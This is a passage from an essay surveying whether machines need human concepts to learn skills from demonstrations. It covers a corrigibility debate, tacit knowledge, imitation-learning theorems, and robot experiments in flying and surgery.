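Zhu thought a safe machine would at least have to recognise which decisions its user would consider momentous, so that it could ask first. He wanted it to identify each such decision with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. Learning to do this from examples raises the problem of underdetermination again, and Zhu concluded that the machine would need to share the user's sense of what matters.

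Christiano replied that recognising a momentous decision is much easier than making it well. It might take great sophistication to know whether to sign a permanently binding agreement, but its permanence is a clear enough sign that somebody should ask. He thought that simple considerations, such as whether an action is irreversible and how many resources it uses up, would cover most cases. Similarly, a house-sitter from another country may have no idea which things in your attic are precious. If she rings you before throwing anything away, you will have to answer some extra calls, but she won't throw out your grandmother's letters by mistake.

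This seems to be Christiano's best argument, because it describes a way to be safe using a cruder category than the human one. It works less well for harm that builds up without any single irreversible act, such as the harm from a long series of slightly tactless letters to a client. The house-sitter also has to describe what she finds, and if she calls the letters she found in the house "some old paper", you may tell her to throw them out.

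Stuart Armstrong claimed in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that, outside a few simple examples, a strongly corrigible system has to work out what human values are, and that this matters more as its decisions become more powerful and long-term. If he is right, Christiano can't treat keeping people in control as a simple substitute for understanding them.

Christiano also suspected Zhu of imagining a machine that was very clever in some ways and implausibly stupid in others. He thought that even existing systems would predict which actions people would consider potentially catastrophic better than Zhu's would. Dai didn't find the combination implausible. The proposed system had two parts, one that divided up tasks and one that learned from the results, and a weakness in either would make the whole system stupid in some area.

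Experiments that measure how well a machine predicts people's judgements can't easily show how often it would make a catastrophic mistake. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, a later essay, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI to reject catastrophically dangerous options when it has a real chance to take them, but they can't safely test this by giving it that chance. They have to infer what it would do from its behaviour in safer situations, or from what they can learn about its internal workings.

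### Bodies and needs

Zhu suspected that even understanding some tacit knowledge might require a human cognitive architecture. He also thought that a machine that starts out very different from a person can learn to represent the world as that person does only by becoming much more intelligent, and that by then nobody should trust it. Christiano was not convinced that a machine of roughly human intelligence would be worse than people at modelling people. He expected how well a machine models people to depend mostly on its capacity and on what it was trained to predict.

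The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long argued that the obstacle for machines was their lack of a human body. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he criticised programs that represented the world as a list of facts and searched the list for the relevant ones. People rarely need to search this way, he argued, because their bodies and needs already make some things stand out. In the introduction to the 1979 edition, he used the example of a chair. Chairs have no common shape, and what makes something a chair is that people can sit on it. Understanding this involves knowing how bodies bend and what it is to be tired.

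Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart applied the argument to neural networks in *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). A network can learn from examples without a list of facts, so the older criticism doesn't apply. But it still has to generalise, and the brothers thought it would generalise as people do only if it shared the human sense of what counts as an appropriate response. They thought a network that learned from its own experience would have to have human needs and emotions and a humanlike body, including its vulnerability to injury, to share that sense.

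The Dreyfuses contrasted such a network with one whose trainer specifies which associations it should make. A machine that learns from demonstrations is closer to the second kind. It has never been tired, but its records contain many choices made by tired people. Whether those choices contain enough information about tiredness is an empirical question that the Dreyfuses' argument doesn't resolve.

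Collins offered a human counterexample, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands. She had learned about the world largely from people talking and reading to her, and she spoke about it intelligently and fluently. Collins took this as evidence that someone can acquire much of a society's knowledge through its language, with very little of the usual bodily experience. Defenders of Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body, which could be hungry, comfortable or in pain. Her case suggests that a learner doesn't need to have sat on every kind of chair, but it isn't evidence about a learner that has never had any needs.

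The talk *Alignment and Interpretability* discusses *jeong*, a Korean word for a bond that people form slowly. The speaker would have to explain a lot about Korean culture before a foreigner could understand the word, and expects it to be harder to explain to machines, which have no families and no wish to survive. This is a reason to doubt that a machine could have *jeong*, or understand it as a Korean does. A machine might still learn to predict who will feel it for whom, as an anthropologist can learn which foods a community calls unclean. That could be enough for a system that only has to choose a suitable seating plan.

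### Two jade carvers

Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, argues that copying what experts do misses how they interpret a situation. On this account, an expert faces certain constraints, such as a flaw in the material, and has commitments that pull in different directions, such as tradition and innovation. Over the years she settles these conflicts into stable priorities, which then guide her actions. Yuan writes this as

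*A* = *h*(*g*(*f*(*C*, *I*))),

where *C* stands for the constraints and *I* for the expert's commitments. The function *f* turns these into a conflict, *g* turns the conflict into priorities, and *h* turns the priorities into an action, *A*.

Yuan illustrates the model with two imaginary jade carvers and 12 kinds of stone that differ in how cracked they are, how their colour is distributed and whether their shape is regular. One carver is interested in design and treats a severe crack as a natural feature to work with, while the other cares about technical completeness and treats it as a defect to remove. They interpret the stones differently in 83% of the comparisons, and 68% of their steps are different.

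Yuan gave the carvers opposite priorities, so these figures show only that the model behaves as intended, and Yuan presents the example as an illustration, not an empirical test. The example also gives little support to Yuan's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot reveal how an expert thinks. The two carvers treat most stones differently, so anyone who watched them for long enough could tell them apart. A single carver's commitments stay fixed, so under the formula the carver's action depends only on the stone. A learner with enough examples could therefore discover which action goes with which stone without separating the conflict from the priorities.

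Yuan's case is stronger when two experts do the same thing for different reasons. If two carvers both leave smooth, uncracked stones in their original shape, a learner that has seen only such stones won't know what either carver would do with a cracked one. It could find out by watching them work on a few cracked stones, or by asking them what they think a crack is.

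## What demonstrations determine in theory

A learner that watched a jade carver work on enough stones could learn which cut goes with which stone. Most skills are harder to copy because they take many steps, and each step changes the situation for the next. Computer scientists have proved theorems about how much a learner can get from demonstrations of such tasks. Human concepts don't appear in these theorems, but that leaves open whether a learner without those concepts could meet the theorems' conditions.

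### How small errors grow

Suppose a car learns to steer by behaviour cloning from recordings of a careful driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no views from the verge. If the car steers slightly wrong and drifts onto the verge, it has few or no examples of what to do there, and it becomes more likely to steer wrong again.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound on the damage that two of them had proved earlier. Let ε be the clone's error rate in the situations the expert visits, averaged over the steps of the task. If the task has *T* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, the clone's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

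ε*T*².

For ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the bound is 100, the maximum possible loss over 100 steps. So the bound doesn't rule out complete failure, even for a clone that agrees with the driver 99% of the time on the driver's own recordings.

The worst case is a clone that always gets the first step wrong and the other 99 right. Its average error rate is 1%, but if the first mistake puts the car in a ditch, it loses all 100 steps. If instead the clone has a 1% chance of going wrong at every step and can never get out of the ditch, it loses about 37 steps on average, compared with one if mistakes had no lasting effect. A second mistake can also cancel the first, as when a marcher who has lost the rhythm of "left, right" gets back into step by making another mistake. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for a similar case gives about 29 wrong steps.

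Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to supply the missing situations:

1. Train a clone on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the clone drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what he would have done in each of them.
4. Add his answers to the recordings, train a new clone on everything, and return to step 2.

The extra cost is then roughly *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake at once, *u* is 1 and the clone loses about one step in 100. If the road runs along a cliff, *u* can be 100, and the guarantee is no better than before.

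The comparison between 100 and 1 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε is now the error rate in the situations the clones themselves reach, including the verge, where 1% may be harder to achieve. The guarantee also allows for a small added constant, requires many rounds of training, and assumes that some policy available to the learner predicts the expert well in all these situations.

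The third step may be difficult for an expert whose knowledge is tacit, because he has to say how far he would turn the wheel while he watches a film of someone else's mistake, even though he doesn't have to give reasons. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, mentions how firmly to grasp a wet cup as an example of something that is hard to specify but that demonstrations capture. Someone who can show the right grip might still give a poor answer when asked how firmly to hold the cup.

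### Revisions to the bound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the *T*² was partly a result of counting wrong steps. Researchers had for years taken it to mean that recordings alone are a poor way to learn long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra instead considered the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Until the first departure, both are in the same situations, so this chance is the same whether it is measured on the clone's runs or the expert's. If the clone departs in 1% of runs, it loses at most 1% of the reward at stake, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

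Behaviour cloning controls this chance if it maximises the sum of log probabilities, as in the definition given at the beginning. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8*R* log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of demonstrations, *R* is the largest total reward a run can bring, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. With *R* = 1, a million policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 10%. The number of steps does not appear in the formula. If every step carries its own reward, *R* equals *T* and the loss grows in proportion to *T*. Foster and colleagues proved that in general no method can improve on this growth, even if it may question the expert.

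These results assume that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose, and that the learner uses largely the same rule at every step, since otherwise |Π| grows quickly with *T*. If the expert's choices vary at random, the quadratic growth can return. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the clones did not get worse on longer runs. They did get worse on longer strings in a task about closing brackets in the right order, where the expert's policy also becomes more complex with length.

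A clone can exactly match a discrete action such as "turn left", but almost never a continuous one such as a steering angle. With continuous actions, it therefore departs from the expert in almost every run, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow much faster than *T*². In the tasks they constructed, the expert acts smoothly and predictably, and disturbances die away by themselves. Even so, the error of a similarly smooth and simple clone can be larger in use than on the recordings by a factor that grows like 1.05^*T*, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. Inverse reinforcement learning does no better unless the learner can try things out.

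The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same action, like two cars with different steering. Each system has an expert whose corrections keep it stable, and the recorded demonstrations don't show which system the learner is controlling. Corrections that stabilize one system make errors in the other keep growing. Making no corrections would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

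This is a worst case. The walking figure of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, but its errors didn't grow with the length of the run. Simchowitz and colleagues also found several ways to avoid the problem. Plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, so a driver who wobbles and recovers may be a better demonstrator than one who never does. Policies that commit to several actions at once can also work. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

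Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, studied why committing to several actions at once helps robots imitate people. On 90 simulated handling tasks, they could predict a human operator's action best from what was visible ten steps earlier, and less well from what was visible at that moment. Policies that chose one action at a time from an old observation did as well on these tasks as policies that committed to several. Imitation improved here because the learner allowed for how people act, but this seems to involve the timing of their reactions more than their concepts.

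### What asking the expert adds

Two results from 2026 give new reasons to ask the expert about situations the learner reaches itself. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered an expert who sometimes slips, and a learner that should do as well as the expert would without slips. If the expert slips at 5% of steps, about one run in 170 is free of slips when runs have 100 steps, and about one in 28,500 when they have 200. The number of recordings the learner needs can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner can ask the same expert about situations it reaches itself, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially. It can follow the path itself and ask again at each point, so the expert never has to complete a run without slips.

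In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied what a learner must be able to represent. A taxi driver might choose between two equally good streets by a complicated habit involving the weather and what is on the radio. A learner must represent this habit to predict her choices, but it can get passengers home as quickly as she does if it knows only that the streets are equally good. Viano and colleagues proved that a learner can manage without representing such habits if it can represent how well things will go after each action when the expert then takes over, and if it can question the expert about the situations it reaches itself. Recordings of the expert are not enough in general. In simulated control tasks, their method had its largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

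So a learner can do as well as an expert without making all the distinctions she makes. But the theorem is only about results, and the radio does matter if the aim is to turn where she would turn.

### Copying the wrong cue

A clone may predict the expert's actions very well from something that doesn't influence them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) called this causal misidentification. In the usual example, a clone of a driver predicts braking from a dashboard light that shows when the brake is on.

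Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes ten times, for ten frames each. The brake light comes on one frame after he starts braking and goes out one frame after he stops braking. A clone that brakes whenever the light is on gets two frames wrong each time, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends. That is 20 errors in total, so the clone is 98% accurate. A clone that brakes for pedestrians might be only 97% accurate, because the camera misses a few who are partly hidden. Training for accuracy therefore favours the clone that follows the light. On the road, that clone never brakes for pedestrians, because the light it depends on comes on only after the car has started braking.

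Covering the dashboard would force the clone to use its view of the road, which is why de Haan and colleagues say that more information can make a clone worse. They found this problem in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving. Their remedy was to find out which inputs affect the expert's actions by intervening, either letting the learner try things out or questioning the expert. For example, one could switch the light on while the road is clear and ask the driver whether he would brake.

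Human concepts would not prevent this error. "Brake light" is as much a human concept as "pedestrian", and a learner that has both may still pick the wrong one as the cause of the driver's actions. A learner that describes the scene in some unfamiliar way could discover by intervening that one part of it has no effect on those actions. Either learner needs to know what causes the actions, and human concepts may help it find out.

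A related problem arises when the demonstrator perceives something that the learner can't. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, which makes the driver brake and so turns on the light. If the driver instead pulls over because he hears an ambulance, and the recording has no sound, the learner sees a car pull over on an empty road, about once in 200 stretches. However many recordings it gets, it can only pull over at random or not at all. It may also treat its own action as evidence of an ambulance. In the recordings, cars that have pulled over wait until an ambulance has passed, so a clone that pulls over by chance may wait for one that isn't coming. Pedro Ortega and colleagues called this kind of mistake a causal delusion in 2021.

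Adding a microphone would capture the sound, but someone has to know that sound matters. When the expert's knowledge is tacit, he may not be able to tell the engineers what he is responding to. A surgeon steering a colonoscope can feel how hard the bowel resists, but a film of the operation doesn't record that. Films that were expected to reveal the steps surgeons don't mention can therefore also miss information the surgeons use.

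### Why behaviour does not fix goals

A learner could try to avoid some of these problems by working out what the demonstrator wants. But many reward functions explain the same actions, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). For example, a reward of zero everywhere perfectly explains why the cyclist described at the beginning turns right every evening, because if she cared about nothing, turning right would be as good as anything else she could do.

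*Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the problem that several policies may fit the same demonstrations from the problem that several reward functions may explain the same policy. Maximum entropy, a common method, addresses the first problem by choosing the most random policy that fits the demonstrations. It doesn't by itself identify the right reward function.

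More varied demonstrations can narrow the range of goals. If the cyclist loses one point per minute, her habit showed only that she loses more than 0.3 points per lorry (*k* > 0.3). Suppose that on a quiet evening with five lorries she takes the left-hand road. She loses 5 + 5*k* points by turning left and would have lost 8 by turning right, so *k* must be below 0.6. But this calculation assumes that she never makes a mistake.

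Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They described a person by two things, a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns goals into actions, including its faults. The cyclist's right turns then fit at least three descriptions:

- She prefers the right-hand road and is good at getting what she wants.
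- She prefers the left-hand road and always does the opposite of what would serve her.
- She has no preferences, and turning right is a reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations can't rule out the second and third descriptions, odd as they are. Any pair of goals and planner that explains a person's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The odd descriptions are hardly more complicated than the behaviour, since "Whatever she does is a reflex" adds only a few words to a list of what she does. A realistic account, with human goals and human weaknesses, may well be longer.

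The three descriptions can agree about everything the cyclist would do in any situation, so further demonstrations can't separate them. This differs from the philosophers' problem of choosing between rules that fit the examples so far. The choice between descriptions makes no difference to a machine that only has to act as she would, but it matters a great deal if the machine is supposed to help her get what she wants, because a machine using the second description would steer her among the lorries.

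The missing information has to come from assumptions about how people make mistakes. A common assumption is that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so they usually pick the better one and make large mistakes less often than small ones. Suppose there are no lorries, the left-hand road saves three minutes, and β is 0.5 per minute. Someone who cares only about time would take the slower road about 18% of the time. One right turn could easily be a slip, but such a person would almost never make twenty in a row, so the learner should conclude that she likes something about the right-hand road.

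It would be wrong if she didn't know the left-hand road existed. A good model of people has to include ignorance, habit and forgetfulness as well as random slips. But a machine can have such a model without thinking like a person. A chess program can predict that beginners will overlook knight forks without overlooking them itself. People may well use their own minds as a model when they interpret one another, and a machine built like us could do the same, but the theorem requires only that the assumptions come from something besides the behaviour.

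### Features the learner lacks

Even with a good model of human error, a learner fails if it cannot represent what the person cares about. Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee across a table and scores paths by their length and their height above the table. Its owner keeps pushing the arm sideways so that the cup doesn't pass over her laptop, which makes the path 80 centimetres long instead of 60. Of the robot's two features, only length has changed, so it concludes that she likes long paths and starts making detours on empty tables.

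Andreea Bobu and colleagues studied this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Their robot estimates how well any combination of its features could explain what the person did. If the best explanation is poor, it treats the correction as weak evidence and changes its behaviour very little. In the example, a wish for long paths would not explain why the owner always pushes the arm away from the laptop. The robot avoids learning the wrong lesson, but it will still carry the coffee over the laptop next time. To learn to avoid the laptop, it needs a new feature, which some robots get by asking people.

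Foster and colleagues give a corresponding result for behaviour cloning scored by wrong steps. If even the best policy available to the learner disagrees with the expert at a share ε₀ of the steps, the loss can be as large as

*RT* × (log(|Π|/δ)/*n* + ε₀),

apart from a constant factor. Further demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. If every step carries a reward, so that *R* = *T* = 100, and ε₀ = 0.01, the second term alone comes to 100, and the clone may fail completely however much data it has.

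These results require the learner to distinguish between situations that the demonstrator treats differently. If a laptop never moves, a set of forbidden coordinates would work as well as the concept of a laptop. If the laptop moves from day to day, the learner needs something that tracks its position, but that could be a patch of pixels no person would pick out.

The learner's body can also be a limitation. Burnwal and colleagues note that standard learning from demonstration assumes that the expert and learner can take the same actions, with the same effects. A slow robot can't copy a fast one action by action, however well it represents what the fast one is doing.

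### What the theorems require

The conditions behind these results fall under four headings.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Coverage: demonstrations or corrections from the situations the learner will meet | A small error leads to places where nobody has shown it what to do |
| Observability: access to whatever the expert responds to | It pulls over at random, or brakes for the light |
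| An expressive enough policy class | Some errors remain however many demonstrations it gets |
| A suitable bias about rules, causes and human mistakes | It settles on a rule or a goal that fits the records and fails elsewhere |

None of these conditions requires the learner to group situations as people do. If the learner can choose the expert's policy, the guarantee of Foster and colleagues holds however it represents that policy. This counts against the first of the four claims, that a machine needs human-like representations to match the demonstrator in familiar situations.

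These theorems mostly don't cover the second claim, about new situations, because they assume that the learner will face the same task, with the same kinds of starting point, as in the demonstrations. How the learner handles a new situation such as the roadworks therefore depends on its bias.

They are more relevant to the third claim, which concerns learning from few demonstrations. In the earlier example, choosing among a million policies took about 1,400 demonstrations, and choosing among 10^1000 would take about 184,000. A learner that rules out most policies in advance therefore needs far fewer demonstrations, as long as it keeps the right policy. Sharing the demonstrator's concepts could be an excellent way to rule out policies, and so could any other accurate knowledge of the task.

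Guarantees about average loss are poorly suited to the fourth claim, which is about errors that people would find serious. A clone that matches the cyclist perfectly on 999 evenings and rides under a lorry on the next loses at most a thousandth of the total reward. If the accident is counted as 1,000 times worse than wasting an ordinary evening, *R* becomes 1,000 times larger, and the same guarantee requires 1.4 million demonstrations.

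## Machines trained on demonstrations of physical skill

The theorems describe what a learner can do if it meets certain conditions, and engineers have to find out whether real machines meet them. Engineers have been training machines to copy human skills since about 1990. They gave most of these machines some human structure, such as names for the steps of a task, and the machines learned the rest. A few studies also removed some of that structure to see what effect this had.

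### Cloning pilots

In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) built an autopilot from records of people flying a simulated aircraft. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes how they built it. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, taking off, climbing to 2,000 feet, following a set course, turning back and landing. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the movement along with readings such as altitude, airspeed, compass heading and the tilt of the wings. This produced about 90,000 records. A program called C4.5 then turned each pilot's records into decision trees, one for each control. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules.

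One pilot's take-off rule was to pull back on the stick once the plane was moving and stop when the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon. The autopilot also copied the pilot's reaction time, so the nose kept rising to about 11 degrees, close to the angle the pilot usually reached. A pilot describing the take-off from memory would probably not have mentioned the 4-degree threshold.

The autopilot flew very smoothly. The pilots' records contained many stray movements, some from inconsistency and some to make up for lapses of attention. Sammut and colleagues pruned the trees, removing branches near the tips until the autopilot could no longer control the plane, and kept the smallest trees that still worked. These did not reproduce the pilots' stray movements. Donald Michie, one of the team, had reported this "clean-up effect" with two other colleagues in 1990.

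Suppose in some situation a pilot eases the stick to the left 90 times out of 100, and does something else for no good reason the other ten. A clone that always takes the most common action goes left every time, so it flies better than the pilot it copied. But this removes only inconsistent mistakes, so if the pilot starts every turn too late, the clone will too.

The rules were also brittle. They linked readings to control movements and contained no goals. Bain and Sammut wrote that the clone could "fail entirely" in a situation unlike any in the records. If a gust turned the plane to a heading that no pilot had flown at that stage, the rules would still produce some control movement, but nothing in them referred to getting back to the runway.

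People had supplied much of the structure. Sammut and colleagues divided the flight into seven stages and wrote a program by hand to recognise which stage the plane had reached. They also chose the readings, mostly quantities that pilots already use. C4.5 found the thresholds and combinations. In a left turn, one tree banks the plane until the wings reach a certain tilt, and another raises the nose when the wings are tilted. Together they produce a coordinated turn, although neither tree refers to the other and the autopilot has no concept of one. This is some evidence against the first claim, about familiar situations, but it is weak because the machine relied on human quantities throughout.

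Isaac and Sammut's *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (2003) describes a program that learned a pilot's goals separately from the skill of reaching them. The clones could then reuse what they had learned on a route that included new manoeuvres. This fits the second claim, about new situations, because goals are part of how pilots think about flying. But targets such as a heading or a rate of climb draw only modestly on human concepts, and an engineer who had never met a pilot might have chosen the same ones from the physics of flight.

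### Clipping and cutting

According to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, 86% of 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023 only assist a surgeon who stays in control. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to do part of a gallbladder removal by itself, putting three clips on a bile duct and three on an artery, then cutting both. The robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which were in its training data.

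Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the training data in *ImitateCholec*. They divided the procedure into 17 steps and recorded about 18,000 demonstrations, totaling some 20 hours, on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. In about 5,000 demonstrations, the demonstrator deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then recovered, to show the robot what to do after a mistake.

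An experienced surgical resident trained the two demonstrators, who were research assistants without clinical jobs. One of them recorded about 94% of the demonstrations, so the robot mostly copies one person. Surgeons tend to leave steps out of their explanations, so the resident may not have taught the assistants everything, and anything left out would also be missing from the recordings the robot learned from.

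*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes a system of two neural networks. Every three seconds, the first network takes the five latest camera images and selects the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also decides whether something has gone wrong and, if so, picks one of 18 corrections, such as moving the right arm to the right. The second network receives either the step or the correction and produces about two seconds of movement. The first network chose the right step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot still finished every operation, presumably because the first network could choose again three seconds later.

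People still had to load the clips and change the instruments. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved its instruments less than an expert surgeon did, and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. The smoothness resembles the clean-up effect, although the robot had copied a different person.

Eight successes out of eight are consistent with a true success rate as low as 63%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crosses the duct, so the recordings don't show how to deal with such an artery.

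In this system, people supplied the list of steps and the vocabulary of corrections. The list followed terms from a 2021 consensus among surgeons. The robot learned to find the tubes, recognize when a step was finished, and move the instruments.

Kim and colleagues also tested a version without this hierarchy, which went straight from images to movements. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) reports that the hierarchy made the robot better at recovering from its mistakes. This seems to be only weak evidence that human concepts help, because removing the hierarchy removes both the names of the steps and the network that reviews recent images and decides whether to correct course. A better test would keep both networks and replace the 17 human steps with divisions the machine found itself.

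Other designs suggest that this kind of hierarchy isn't the only option. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) presents a single policy that needs no multi-stage pipeline and no cameras on the robot's wrists. The paper reports that the policy performs as well as or better than earlier systems across a range of surgical tasks. The policy instead gets help from a network, tuned on artificial surgical scenes, that works out three-dimensional shape from the endoscope's two views.

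### A thousand tasks from one demonstration each

Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, made a cleaner comparison with everyday tasks such as folding clothes and opening oven doors. They divided each movement into two phases. In the first, the robot positions its gripper, for example by holding a plug in front of a socket, and the route it takes doesn't matter. In the second, it makes the precise movement, such as pushing the plug in. They then used the same behaviour cloning method to train a single policy for whole movements and, for comparison, a separate policy for each phase.

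The two separate policies did better. The researchers tested four systems that used this division. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, the division made learning about ten times as efficient.

The best of the four, called MT3, hardly learns from its demonstrations in the usual sense. It stores them and works as follows:

1. It reads a description of the task, such as opening an oven door downward, and finds the stored demonstrations of that kind of task.
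2. From these it picks the one whose object is most like the object in front of it in shape and position.
3. It moves the gripper to the same position relative to the new object.
4. It repeats the recorded movement without checking how things are going.

MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than every other system did with 50. The researchers then recorded one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks in 17 hours. MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of its attempts at these tasks, and in 68% of its attempts at 100 further tasks with objects it had no demonstration for.

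People supplied the two phases, the names of the tasks and the geometry for lining up the gripper. A ready-made vision model used the object's name to find it in the camera image. The machine mainly had to learn a measure of how alike two shapes are.

These results support a weak form of the third claim, about learning from few demonstrations. Structure built in by people greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. But it did not seem necessary, because the single policy was catching up. Its progress sped up between 10 and 50 demonstrations per task, while the divided systems levelled off. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake them eventually. The single policy also gained more from variety, doing about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 spread over 12. It is also unclear whether the division is particularly human, since getting into position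 before acting makes sense for any machine with an arm.

MT3's failures are more informative about the second claim. When grasping a kettle, it sometimes approached from the wrong side, because it compared overall shapes and the spout is small relative to the body. People rarely make this mistake, since they can see from the spout which way the kettle faces. But a system that compared shapes in more detail could also avoid the mistake without a concept of pouring.

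MT3's failure to swipe a card through a cash register is harder to attribute to poor measurement. MT3 could match the register as a whole, but the slot is in a different place on different registers. To use a new register, the robot needs a way to find the slot wherever it is. That could be our concept of a slot, or a detector that responds to some pattern of edges and shadows for which people have no word.

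### Models that start from the web

Many general-purpose robot models now start as a network trained on text and pictures from the web. Engineers then train the network on recordings from robots, so that it produces movements from camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the needle". These vision-language-action models learn human categories from the web data, before engineers train them on any demonstrations.

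Those categories do not always let such models learn a new skill from few demonstrations. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a suturing benchmark called *SutureBot* (2025), three well-known general-purpose models did significantly worse than a smaller model trained only on SutureBot's own recordings, about six hours of them. The smaller model completed 3 out of 10 sutures from start to finish without anyone stepping in. Familiarity with needles and thread from pictures on the web evidently did not make up for never having pushed a needle through soft material. The smaller model also used human concepts, since it received instructions on which step to perform.

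SutureBot also tested whether marking where the needle should enter and exit helped the models. The marks appeared to make them more accurate, and a simple point worked best, with average errors of 1.3 mm for the smaller model and 1.0 mm for a general-purpose one. But the picture may not show where a surgeon would choose to put a stitch. If so, the marks helped by adding missing information, which any learner would need however it represented the scene.

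Nelson and colleagues then trained a general-purpose model on much more surgical data. They collected 780 hours of recordings from 20 kinds of medical robot and more than 50 institutions. The resulting model, GR00T-H, completed a whole suturing task in 25% of trials, while the other models they tested never completed it. The trials may have differed from the earlier ones, so the 25% should not be compared with the smaller model's 3 out of 10. Nelson and colleagues also report that GR00T-H needed less data than the other models to adapt to new tasks. That is some support for the third claim, but GR00T-H had both the web training and the surgical recordings. To separate their effects, someone would have to train a network on the same 780 hours without the web training.

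On a longer sequence of 29 suturing steps on animal tissue, GR00T-H had an average success rate of 64%. This average makes the robot seem closer to completing the sequence than it is. If the steps succeed or fail independently, a robot must succeed at each step about 97.6% of the time to have an even chance of completing all 29.

Some of the latest general-purpose models rely less on language. Nelson and colleagues mention Cosmos-Policy, DreamZero and LingBot-VA, whose developers replaced the network trained on language with one trained on internet video. They report strong early results on general handling tasks. If these hold up, knowing how objects move may matter more for physical skill than knowing what people call them. But people chose what to film, so even these models learn from footage that reflects human interests.

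### When the robot's body is different

A person who demonstrates a skill to a robot usually has different hands, joints and senses from the robot. Engineers handle these differences in several ways, some of which leave the robot more to work out than others.

The assistants who trained SRT-H controlled the robot's own arms from a console. They had to work out how to do the job with those arms, so the recordings already contained movements that the robot could make. In effect, people had adapted the task to the robot's body before it began to learn.

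Another approach is for the human and the robot to share only the tool. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes surgeons who operated on live rabbits with hand-held instruments that carried recording devices. The researchers used only these recordings to train a robot to remove the appendix, then tested it on four live rabbits. The robot had to grasp and lift tissue with one arm, bring in a second instrument with the other, and cut with electric current. It completed the operation in three of the four, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds each time.

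In the fourth animal, the robot's left arm started in an awkward position, and a safety limit stopped it before the learned policy could act. This failure came from the difference between the surgeon's body and the robot's, because a recording of a surgeon's instrument shows where the tip goes but not how a robot should bend its joints to get there. With only four animals, the true success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 99%.

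Engineers can also record only the person's movement and have each robot produce the same result in its own way. EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* (2026) describes a method called Kinematic Intelligence. Motion-capture equipment recorded a person pushing a wooden block off a conveyor belt, placing it on a table and throwing it into a basket. The researchers converted these movements into general movement strategies and worked out how far each robot's joints could move and which positions it had to avoid. Three commercial robots with quite different designs then split the sequence between them, and it still worked when the researchers changed which robot did which step.

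Here the demonstration supplied the movement, and the engineers supplied the knowledge of the robots' bodies. The robots evidently did not need to represent the task in terms of a human arm. This agrees with Carlotta Pavese's proposal that a practical representation breaks a task down into operations the performer can execute. The three robots could share a description of the block's path while differing in all the lower-level operations used to move it. However, the announcement does not give the robots' failure rate, and pushing, placing and throwing a block require much less delicate control than surgery.

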